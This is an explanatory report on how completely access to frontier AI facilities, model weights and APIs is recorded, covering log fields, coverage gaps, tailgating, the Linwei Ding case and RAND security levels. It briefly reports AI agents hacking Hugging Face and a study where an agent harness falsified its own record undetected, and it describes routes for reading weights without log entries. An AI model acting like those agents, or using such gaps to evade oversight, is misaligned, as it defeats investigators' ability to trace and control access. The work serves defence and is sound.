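# How complete are records of access to frontier AI facilities, model weights and APIs?

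## What an access record contains and when it is complete

Developers of frontier AI, the companies that train the most capable models, control access to their facilities, model weights and APIs. The facilities are the buildings and data centres where they train and run models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. An access event is a single instance of someone or something entering a facility, reading weights or using a model. An access record is the set of stored entries that describe such events, and a log is an access record that a machine writes automatically.

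Access records matter most after an incident, such as when a copy of the weights turns up outside the company or somebody uses a customer's account to prepare an attack. An investigator then has to establish who could have had access and who did. The culprit may be an AI agent. The evaluation group METR (2026) describes a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI's own AI agents carried out in July 2026.

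A list of badge or file permissions helps show who could have gained access, but identifying who did requires records of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's email agent had permission to write to any outside address. That permission doesn't establish what the agent sent in March. A permission list also doesn't identify everyone who could have gained access, since a thief using a stolen badge would not be listed under their own name.

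The principal of an access event is the person, service or AI agent that performs it. A service here means a program that runs unattended, such as a nightly job that copies weights to a backup site. A credential is what a system checks before it grants access, such as a badge, password, token or API key. Most systems detect only the credential, which several people may use, because people lend badges and paste keys into scripts that a whole team runs.

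AI agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, further complicate the idea of a principal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a typical chain in which a person delegates a task to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which invokes a tool that calls another agent. Existing authorization software tends to reduce that chain to its most recent caller. An entry that names the executing agent is then accurate but doesn't help an investigator identify the person who set the task.

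### The fields of an entry

A useful entry has seven fields. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Entering a data centre | Reading weights | Using a model through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | a named technician | the backup service | a customer's coding agent, and the employee it works for |
| Credential | badge number | the service's token | API key |
| Object | server hall 2 | one file of a named model | a named model |
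| Action | entry | copy | request for text |
| Time | when the door opened | start and end of the transfer | arrival of the request |
| Place | the door's badge reader | the machine that asked for the file | the sender's network address |
| Outcome | admitted or refused | amount copied, or refusal | answer, error or refusal |

The US standards agency NIST has a similar list in its catalogue of security controls. Under this list, a record should include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, processes and objects involved. The credential is not listed separately. This omission is easy to overlook, but it causes problems later because the user name in a log generally comes from the credential. The log shows whose account was used, and a reader takes the account holder to be the person who used it.

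A July 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, sets a longer minimum for AI agents (IETF, 2026). Each audit entry would have to name the agent, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the action requested and the decision. The draft also calls for a time and a correlation identifier, a number shared by all entries about one request, so that investigators can join them across systems. Zhao, discussing a September draft with a matching list, objects that the list covers the action but omits the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The same objection applies to weights. An entry that records a read of a weights file without the amount or destination does not show whether someone loaded the model to serve customers or stole it.

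Which fields an entry needs depends on what someone will later want to know. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that holds only each action, its time and whether the rules permitted it. No analysis of that log can establish whether protected data left the controlled environment, because the log may show that a program sent something, but not what class of data it sent or across what kind of boundary. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but, as Zhao points out, does not name the records that would settle a particular claim.

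An investigator who also wants to know why an AI agent acted as it did needs more than the seven fields. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

### Five ways a record falls short

An access record can be incomplete in several ways, and it can have one fault without the others. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make this argument about records of AI agents in *Auditable Agents*, where they assess records on five dimensions, including whether a record allows a check against policy. For the narrower question of who had access, a slightly different division is more useful: an event with no entry, an entry with a missing field, an entry that no longer exists, an entry that someone has altered, and an entry that identifies a credential but not its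 user.

Coverage is the share of access events that some system recorded. It can fall below 100% by accident or by decision. NIST accepts that an organisation may want to be able to log every file access but do so only in specific circumstances, because of the burden on performance. Model weights are also files, so this choice, though sensible for an office file server, could leave unlogged the reads an investigator cares about.

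A log entry can exist and still lack the fields that investigators need. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. Such a log can score well on coverage and still be nearly useless for reconstructing events afterwards. They also prove something that they call "not a deep result" but that matters in practice. If compliance with a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can determine compliance from the record, however many events it contains.

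Retention is how long an organisation keeps entries, which determines whether they still exist when someone needs them. Many entries expire on schedule. Others disappear when storage runs out, and NIST lists overwriting the oldest entries as one response to a full log. Entries can also be lost by accident. In Zhao's email case, a server's log of approvals for one hour was lost in a storage migration. The agent had sent an email during that hour, and no surviving record shows that it was approved. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because approval may have been given and the record of it lost.

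Integrity means that stored entries match what the system wrote and that nobody has altered or deleted them. A missing entry may have expired on schedule, which is a retention loss, or been removed to hide an event, which is a breach of integrity, and the gap in the log may look the same in both cases. The people best placed to remove entries are often those under investigation. NIST warns that users with high privileges who are subject to an audit may inhibit logging or modify records, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk in software, where an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover.

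Attribution means linking an entry to the principal responsible, not just to the credential used. In another part of Zhao's case, the mail system logged four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's own log contained three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Knowing which account was used does not establish who sent the email. NIST suggests recording the individual identities behind group accounts. For some actions, it asks for "irrefutable evidence" that a given individual, or a process acting for one, performed them, and it names digital signatures as one way to provide this. However, even a valid signature directly shows only that someone used a key.

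### How the losses combine

Suppose that systems recorded 99% of a developer's access events over some period, that 95% of those entries still exist, and that investigators can tie 80% of the surviving entries to a principal. The share of events for which they can say who was responsible is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75.

In this example, 9,900 of 10,000 events produced an entry, 9,405 of those entries survive, and 7,524 of the surviving entries can be traced to a principal. Of the 2,476 events that can't be traced, 100 never had an entry, 495 had one that no longer exists, and 1,881 have an entry that identifies only a credential. Perfect coverage would increase the share of events traced to a principal by less than one percentage point, whereas raising attribution from 80% to 90% would increase it to about 85%.

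The multiplication assumes that each figure is a share of what survived the previous step, but real measurements may not take that form. For example, a security team might have calculated the 80% from all 9,900 entries before any were lost. If the 495 lost entries were all unattributable, investigators can attribute 79% of events. If they were all attributable, the figure is 74%. The gap is modest here because few entries were lost, and it widens as losses grow.

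The sum leaves out two of the five shortfalls, because it treats every surviving entry as true and the fields as sufficient to answer the question "who?". The figure will be lower for an investigator who also needs to know how much of a file somebody copied.

More seriously, 75% is an average over all events, most of which are routine, so it is not the chance of identifying a thief. Someone who sets out to steal weights has strong reason to choose an unlogged route, a shared account, or a time when the records will soon be deleted, so the events that matter most may well be among the missing 25%.

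### Why a log is no evidence of its own completeness

A figure such as 99% coverage cannot come from the log alone. A log with two entries, *a* and *b*, could come from a history in which only those two events happened, or from one in which a third event, *c*, left no entry. Any method that reads only the log must return the same answer for both histories, so a verdict of "complete" would be wrong for the second. Zhao proves a formal version of this and shows that signatures do not change it, since a signature covers only the entries that exist. A gap in serial numbers reveals a deleted entry, but not an event that never reached the logging system, because that event never had a number.

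An authentic badge entry can establish that a technician entered the server hall, but no number of entries from the same system can establish that nobody else did. Financial auditors test these two matters separately, as occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record). Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of coverage does not by itself distinguish a phase of an agent's work that never occurred from one that occurred without a record. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

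This difficulty also occurs in working software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what they do. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, or a call with an argument it did not accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of the 28 runs in one set that used the software as released. Each of those records looked complete and orderly. The researchers found the gaps only because they kept a second record of the same events, made by a different system.

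Most records had no such gaps. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. However, a reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was one of them.

They also made a different harness falsify its record as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The harness protected its record with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits break the chain. All 28 chains still verified, because the entries were already false when the harness sealed them. Close reading did little better on the omissions. One AI examiner judged 7 of the 14 shortened records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. These rates come from records of software agents and can't be extended to badge systems or weight storage. But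 a badge system's record can also be incomplete without anyone editing it, because when an employee holds a door open for a stranger, the system correctly logs only the employee's entry.

### Recording an event and noticing it

A log entry can be correct and still go unread for weeks. NIST treats recording access and reviewing the records as separate duties, and the measures above concern only recording. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in with its own tests only after staff found evidence in system logs, days after the intrusion had ended. People can also notice access that was never recorded, as when a guard sees a visitor whom no badge reader registered.

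The absence of an alert gives an investigator only weak evidence that nothing happened, because an alert depends on a rule or a person picking out the event, and the log may still contain an entry that nobody noticed. A delay in noticing an event also leaves less time to retrieve its records before they are deleted. If a developer deletes door log entries after 30 days and first suspects a theft 60 days after it happened, the entries from that day will be gone, even if the log had full coverage at the time.

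## Recording entry to buildings and data centres

A technician who visits a data centre to repair a server running a frontier model may pass six kinds of control before reaching the rack (the cabinet that holds the server). Each kind leaves a different record, and few sites have all six at every door.

At reception, a guard checks a visitor's identity document against a list of expected visitors, notes the time and hands over a temporary badge. This may be the only time anyone compares a name with a document, and it covers only people who come through reception. In some offices, the only record of a visitor is what the host typed in beforehand. Such an entry shows that somebody expected a visitor of that name, but not whether the visitor came, sent a colleague instead, or ever left.

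A badge reader logs each use of a badge but doesn't count people. If a second person follows a badge holder through the door, which security staff call tailgating, the log has one entry for two people. A sensor on the door frame can add an entry when the door stays open too long, but that entry doesn't include a name.

A biometric scanner compares a technician's fingerprint or iris with the template the site stored when it enrolled her. Unlike a badge reader alone, it detects when someone else uses her badge, but it doesn't detect someone who follows her through the door. If the scanner fails and a guard lets people in, the only record is what the guard writes down.

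A one-person door, or mantrap, is meant to stop a second person from following a badge holder in. It is a small chamber with a door at each end, and the second door unlocks only after the first has closed. Two people can still squeeze in together. slashsec's *Tailgating at Mantrap* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of physical security techniques, recommends monitoring both the door's log and video for two people entering on one badge read. A rack full of servers won't fit through a mantrap, so a data centre also needs a wide delivery door, which the mantrap's log doesn't cover.

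The last barrier is a lock on the rack or on a cage, which is a fenced area around one tenant's racks. An electronic lock records much the same entry as a badge reader. If the lock uses a metal key, the only record is a sign-out sheet, if the site keeps one. Neither kind of lock records which server a technician touched.

Cameras record people instead of credentials, so footage is a valuable second record for all the other controls. But footage doesn't identify anyone until a person or a program matches a face to a name, and it shows only what was in view.

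### Exits, emergencies and the landlord's staff

Most of these controls apply to people entering. For fire safety, many doors open from the inside at the push of a bar or button, without a badge or a log record. An investigator can then tell when a technician arrived but not when she left, and so can't list who was in the server hall at a given time.

A fire alarm makes entry records even less complete, because on many systems it releases the locks. Everyone leaves, and some may return through doors that no longer require a badge. The log may contain only one entry for the whole episode, showing that the alarm unlocked the doors.

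When a developer rents its offices, the building owner's cleaners, electricians and cooling engineers also need to get in. They may use master keys or badges from the owner's system, so the developer's own log can omit people who come every week, even if every entry in it is correct.

### How often people enter unrecorded

*A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) describes a staged attack at the University of Oslo's Department of Informatics. Two colleagues, K and V, entered the building together at 22:41 on K's card. K scanned it again for the lifts and to enter the eighth floor, with V beside him. V then took the stairs to the ninth floor and got into a third colleague's office, which had a lock that required a private passcode. He had planned to leave on K's card too, but K had already left his office, so V had to scan his own card to get off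 the eighth floor and out of the building.

The card log records V leaving the building but not entering it. That exit is the only sign of him in the log, and it was recorded only because the building required a card to leave and K had not waited. With a push-button exit, V's card would not have appeared in the log.

Cheh, Thakore and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating*, searched for such contradictions systematically by working out physical constraints on how people can move through a building, then looking for card taps that violate them. For example, someone who opens an inner room without having opened the only door that leads to it probably followed someone else through that door. They found 3,999 instances of tailgating in 17 months of logs from one railway station, or nearly eight a day.

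The true number could well be higher, because a person who follows others both in and out without tapping a card leaves no contradiction in the log. Cheh and colleagues acknowledge that card taps don't reveal every kind of movement, and they add other physical data about who was in a space. Calculating a rate from the count would also require knowing how many people actually went through the doors, which a card log doesn't record. One way to estimate that number is to compare badge entries with a list of people seen on camera.

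No comparable measurement for an AI developer's offices or data centres appears to be public. The railway figure is a poor substitute because a busy station and a guarded server hall differ in layout, staffing and foot traffic. It does show that tailgating can be routine at a critical infrastructure site, and that a log can contain thousands of signs of it.

Researchers have also used door logs to look for insiders who misuse access that their employer gave them. *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* (Cheh, Thakore and colleagues, 2019) argues that door records are useful for this, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what people did on computers. Cheh's dissertation, *Protecting critical infrastructure systems using cyber, physical, and socio-technical models* (2019), describes the approach, which builds models of normal movement from a railway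 station's past logs and flags new accesses that depart from them. The system became more likely to flag an intruder as the suspicious sequence of movements grew longer.

Such a system is unlikely to detect theft by a technician whose normal rounds include the racks, since she can steal from one without changing her route. If someone lends out a badge, the system also records the borrower's movements under the owner's name.

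### The case of Linwei Ding

The US prosecution of Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on the software for Google's AI data centres, involves a lent badge. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had guards, cameras on most building entrances and badge readers at the front doors, and some floors required further badge access. Guests had to register in advance and stay with an escort. Google also kept badge times and locations in one database with the network addresses from which employees logged in. If somebody used an account from one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

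According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. The badge records therefore showed Ding entering the building when he was not there. Google's investigators discovered this on about 29 December, when they watched footage from the entrance. The employee told them that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be working from the office. Prosecutors said at trial that the employee was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

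The investigators watched the footage at about the time Google learned that Ding had pitched to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. The footage was three to four weeks old by then, so a two-week retention period would have left investigators with only the badge entries. A check like the location signal works only when two records conflict, so it won't detect an absent employee who doesn't log in or whose login appears to come from the right place.

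The theft was digital and began long before the badge scans. According to the indictment, Ding first uploaded files in May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files over the following year. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. The files were about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, and the charges did not concern model weights.

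Google logged employees' activity on its network, including file transfers. Passing the files through Apple Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection, but the uploads were still in his network history when Google searched it in December 2023, about 19 months after the first. Earlier that month, Google had detected a newer upload. On 8 December, one of the days when his badge was used in his absence, Ding told an investigator that he wanted the newly uploaded files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, and did not mention the earlier files.

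Ding's lawyers argued at trial that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. If so, a list of permissions would hardly have narrowed the search.

The jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding was appealing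 in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

None of the 14 counts was about the badge, so the jury did not have to decide whether the scans happened as prosecutors described. The department's announcement of the verdict doesn't mention the badge either. The allegation is still specific, and it rests on video and the helper's own account to Google.

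### When a cloud company holds the record

Google could check its badge log against its own cameras because it held both. A developer that rents space or computing may hold neither. If it leases a cage in someone else's data centre, it may be able to fit its own locks and cameras there, while the landlord keeps the records for the lobby and the loading dock. If it rents computing from a cloud company, it usually has no cage. The cloud company controls the servers, decides who repairs them and keeps the door logs. The contract determines what the developer can see, which may be only an auditor's report that the controls work, without the log entries.

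In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Habryka argues that this leaves a weakness in Anthropic's security. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is the company's public statement of the precautions it will take as its models grow more capable. In the version then in force, Anthropic promised that the weights of certain models would be highly protected against most attackers, and it listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

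Customers could use Anthropic's model, Claude, in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds and, from the day of Habryka's post, in Microsoft's cloud. Habryka infers that copies of the weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that Anthropic has cameras in all of them, or door logs that it can verify nobody has tampered with. Even if it did, he argues, it could do little to confirm that the servers were where the host said they were, or that the cameras covered them. An espionage team backed by a senior executive at the host could therefore reach a machine, make small changes to the access logs and extract the weights. Protecting a machine's memory from someone with unlimited physical access is extremely difficult, and most of the measures that would help were not standard in data centres.

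Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. In the discussion under the post, he estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same standard in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, instead said that the policy did not cover this threat. An update in May had excluded "sophisticated insiders", which he took to include people at a cloud host with authorised access to the weights. He also doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but had no authorised access to the weights would find the weights hard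 to extract, though he was not confident.

Much of the argument was then about how many people "insider" covers. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and said he would push for a clearer policy. The two were partly counting different groups, since Habryka meant everyone who could get to the machines. An investigator needs that larger list, because a person can open a rack without being authorised to read the data stored in it.

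Neither reply addressed the door logs, so Habryka's view of what Anthropic can check remains an outsider's inference. His point about trusting the logs holds whatever the contracts say, because a log that only the host controls is weak evidence about the host's own staff. If the host sent the developer a copy every day, the developer could detect later edits, but not a visit that the host never logged.

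## Recording access to model weights

A technician at the right rack and a thief who breaks in over the network both have to read the weights. Whether that leaves a log entry depends largely on which copy they read. A developer that serves one model to customers may hold dozens of copies, on systems that keep different logs or none.

Copies of the weights first appear during training, when the training job saves them periodically so that it can resume after a fault. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and a late one can be nearly as good as the finished model. When training ends, engineers put the chosen version in a storage bucket, a named container for files on a cloud service. The servers that answer customers' requests, called inference servers, fetch the files from the bucket. They often keep a copy on a local disk (a cache) and load the weights into the memory of their accelerators,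 the specialised chips that run the model. Backups add more copies, as do cloud companies that sell the model from their own data centres and outside evaluators that test it on their own machines.

| Copy | Log that could record a read | What the entry would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Storage log | The job's account, the file and the time | The researcher who started the job |
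| Release copy in a bucket | Storage log, key-management log | The account, file, amount and sender's address | What the reader did with the file |
| Cache on a server's disk | Host log | Who logged in and which programs they ran | Usually, which files they read |
| Accelerator memory | Host log | That a program using the chip started | The read itself |
| Backup | Backup system's log | Who restored it, and where | Reads of the restored copy |
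| Cloud partner's copy | The partner's logs | Whatever the partner records and shares | Anything it doesn't share |
| Evaluator's copy | The evaluator's logs | Whatever the evaluator records and shares | Anything it doesn't share |

A storage log records requests to a bucket, a key-management log records requests for the keys that unlock encrypted files, and a host log records what happens on one machine. A network log can show the addresses at each end of a transfer and the amount of data sent, but not which files the transfer contained.

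Suppose an inference server loads a one-terabyte model stored as 200 files. If read logging is on, the storage log gains at least 200 entries under the service's name. The key-management log may gain only one. The host log shows that the inference program started, and the network log shows about a terabyte moving from storage to the server. If an engineer later logs in to the server and copies the cached files to another machine, the storage and key-management logs gain no entries. The network log shows about a terabyte leaving the server, but only the host log has the engineer's name.

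### Why reads go unrecorded

An inference server reads the weights from storage once and then answers requests for weeks. The storage log has one set of entries for that period, all under the service's name, however many people use the model. The API records customers' requests separately, but staff can reach the weights without making a request. If 12 engineers can log in to the server, any of them may be able to copy the weights from its disk or memory. NIST suggests recording the individuals behind shared accounts, but that wouldn't help with the storage log here, because none of the 12 would be using the service's account.

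The largest cloud companies generally don't log reads of stored files unless the customer asks. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, records changes to a storage bucket's settings by default, but customers have to turn on and pay for a record of reads. Amazon also offers a separate access log for buckets, which is off by default and delivers entries only on a best-effort basis. Google Cloud leaves data access logs off by default for most services, and Microsoft's Azure doesn't log individual reads until the customer configures it to. Training jobs make many storage requests, so teams trying to limit costs have the most reason to leave logging off for the buckets that hold checkpoints.

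Amazon logs requests to its key-management service by default, which can partly make up for missing records of file reads. However, a bucket can reuse one key for many files over a period to reduce the number of requests. The log then identifies the bucket rather than the file, and most reads have no entry of their own.

An administrator may also be able to work below the level that a log covers. A host log runs inside a machine's operating system. Someone who controls the underlying software that divides a physical server into virtual machines can copy a virtual machine's disk or memory without logging in to it, so the host log doesn't record the copy.

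Confidential computing is a way to close this route. The hardware isolates data while a program uses it, so even the server's administrator can't read it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND (2024), reported overwhelming agreement among the experts consulted that this was a strategic next step, although the versions then available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. Gaps remained two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reported that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a feature of the server's main processor, and that makers of commercial chips still left physical attacks out of their threat models.

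### RAND's security levels

RAND's report is more than two years old, but later work still uses its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should withstand and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Copies and access | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff | Which account reached the weights, and when |
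| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | All sensitive interactions, in a store that allows no edits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, reached through restricted interfaces | Every approved full copy, with manual checks on a sample of interactions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Separate protected setups, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Logs that hardware protects from edits, with alerts for any unfamiliar behaviour |
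| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, except for production use | As at SL4 |

An SL1 entry leaves out the amount read and its destination.

RAND is not quite consistent about copies of the weights at SL2. Its summary calls it critical to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because other controls depend on that. But its detailed list accepts that there may be several untracked copies on the internal network, for example because a researcher copied the weights to another server. The developer must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. Searching is difficult because a copy need not match the original. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size and has a different digital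 fingerprint.

At SL3, employees can no longer make extra copies on their own. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and leaves a record. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Smaller numbers help investigators because, when a log identifies only a service, the next best evidence is the list of people who could have acted through it.

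RAND also points out that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights. A researcher may therefore hold a readable copy during ordinary work, and banning such copies would stop some of that work unless engineers built new tools.

Limits on outgoing data help with recording because they cap what an unrecorded reader could have taken. At SL4 RAND suggests that all connections together should carry out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year, with the limit built into hardware. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year. If the logs fail for 30 days, at most

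50 × 30/365 ≈ 4.1 gigabytes

can leave over the network in that time. RAND advises treating a model's useful size as a tenth of its stored size or less, to allow for compression and for thieves who need only part of a model. Even then, 4.1 gigabytes is about 4% of the 100 gigabytes that a thief would need. The bound doesn't cover someone who carries out a disk. The experts also disagreed about output limits, which some considered very useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

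### Later work on Security Level 5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues begins to turn the level into requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

They would keep weights in what they call Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each sit in a single building and contain only the systems that need direct access. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the weights. Every program would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it ran in an enclave, so staff could not write and run code there interactively. The list of signed programs would also be a list of everything that should be able to read the weights. Few developers could draw up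 such a list for an ordinary research cluster.

A hardware limit on outgoing data would cap how much could be taken even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted physical media, which network logs would not cover. A developer that adopted the draft would need a record of who held each drive and when.

The draft has no section on audit logs. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The rest of the standard is intended to build on existing government baselines, so the finished version may well include audit logs. The draft's acknowledgments include the security chief of OpenAI and several Anthropic staff, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

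### What developers state about their own logs

Anthropic has published the most detail. It protects its more capable models under a tier called ASL-3, which has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but its own list of measures. Its report on introducing ASL-3 lists limits on outgoing bandwidth and approval by two people. Its February 2026 risk report describes ten controls. A second employee must approve requests to access the weights, privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic also collects logs centrally and scans them for anomalies.

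The storage rule is especially useful for tracing access because it restricts where new copies can appear. The one-sentence description of the logging doesn't specify whether each read of a weights file creates an entry, or which fields an entry contains. No figure is given for the bandwidth limits, so an outsider can't calculate how much data could leave during a gap in the logs. Anthropic claims only that the limits make theft slower and easier to detect, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want a limit that holds even when detection fails.

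The February report also defines "sophisticated insiders", a term that Habryka and Karnofsky argued over, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic does not claim ASL-3 protection against this group. Many of the people named in a log of weight access would belong to it, though Anthropic may still log what they do.

Anthropic's public safety roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a goal of "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027. The company plans to have AI search those records for worrying behaviour by people and by AI systems. The goal shows that Anthropic didn't yet consider its development records comprehensive in October, but it doesn't imply that reads of weights went unrecorded, because it covers much more than weights.

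Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier targets, describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes), which revealed one rare, harmless fault. Such a check could expose someone who had swapped or altered the weights, but it can't identify who read them.

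OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less about logging than Anthropic has. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research weights, and that it was deliberately withholding details of its detection measures. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, but adopted only the principle behind each level, not the specific measures, so it did not commit to keeping any particular log. Both documents are older than Anthropic's list, and a company may log far more than it discloses.

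These are the companies' own descriptions. Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a test of whether any of their logs records every read of the weights. RAND's SL3 includes an outside expert team with employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. Such a team could run this test by trying to copy the weights by several routes and then checking which attempts were logged.

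### Taking an inventory of copies and paths

Before deciding which logs to collect, an investigator needs to know which copies of the weights existed. The investigator can compile a list of copies from training settings, deployment scripts, storage bills and backup schedules. It should identify sets of weights rather than product names. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on rud.is, the Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them. An investigator who asked only about one would therefore miss copies of the other. The list should also cover every company that hosts the model, such as the three outside clouds that offer Claude.

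The investigator then lists every path a person or program could use to read each copy, including repair, debugging and recovery. Some paths lead to new copies. For instance, an administrator who can restore a backup can put it on another machine, so the investigator adds that machine and its own paths to the list. The investigator continues until every copy that a path leads to is on the list.

Each path then gets one of three marks. A path is recorded if every read leaves an entry that shows the reader's own credential, the file and the amount of data read, and the reader can't prevent or edit that entry. It is partly recorded if there are entries but they don't meet this standard. It is unrecorded if the developer has no entry and no right to obtain one.

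A hypothetical developer runs its only model on 20 rented servers. It logs reads from its release and backup buckets, but not from the bucket that holds checkpoints.

| Copy | Path | Who can use it | What the developer has | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release bucket | Inference service loads the files | 1 service | Storage log | Recorded |
| Release bucket | Engineer downloads the files | 6 engineers | Storage log with personal logins | Recorded |
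| Release bucket | Administrator turns off logging, then reads | 3 administrators | An entry for the change, none for the reads | Partly recorded |
| Checkpoint bucket | Training job resumes from a checkpoint | 1 service | Nothing | Unrecorded |
| Checkpoint bucket | Researcher opens a checkpoint | 25 researchers | Nothing | Unrecorded |
| Server disks | Engineer logs in and copies the cache | 12 engineers | The login, but not the copying | Partly recorded |
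| Server disks | Cloud company's staff copy a disk from below | Unknown | Nothing | Unrecorded |
| Accelerator memory | Engineer runs a debugging program | The same 12 engineers | The program's start | Partly recorded |
| Backup bucket | Backup service checks its copy | 1 service | Storage log | Recorded |
| Backup bucket | Administrator restores to a new machine | 3 administrators | The restoration, but no later reads | Partly recorded |
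| Evaluator's machine | Evaluator's staff read the files | Unknown | Nothing | Unrecorded |

Three of the 11 paths are recorded, four are partly recorded and four are unrecorded. A developer that checked only its release bucket would find two of three paths recorded and might think its records were nearly complete. The figure of 3 in 11 doesn't measure how complete the records are either, because the inference service may account for most reads and a thief needs only one path.

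The easiest fix is to turn on read logging for the checkpoint bucket, where 25 researchers can read usable weights without leaving a record. Five paths would then be recorded and two unrecorded, provided the researchers use their own logins. If they use the training job's token instead, the log will show only the job, and their path will still be only partly recorded. Recording the other two paths depends on other organisations, so the developer would need a contract that gives it their logs. Even then, the cloud company's logs might not show its own staff copying a disk.

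An inventory applies to one date. If a theft happened in March and the developer switched on read logging in June, the June settings would make the March records look more complete than they were. The investigator has to rebuild the inventory for March, using old scripts, old staff lists and the log of changes to storage settings. Cloud services usually record changes to settings by default, so an investigator may be able to prove that read logging was off in March, even though no record of the reads exists.

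## Recording who uses a model through an API

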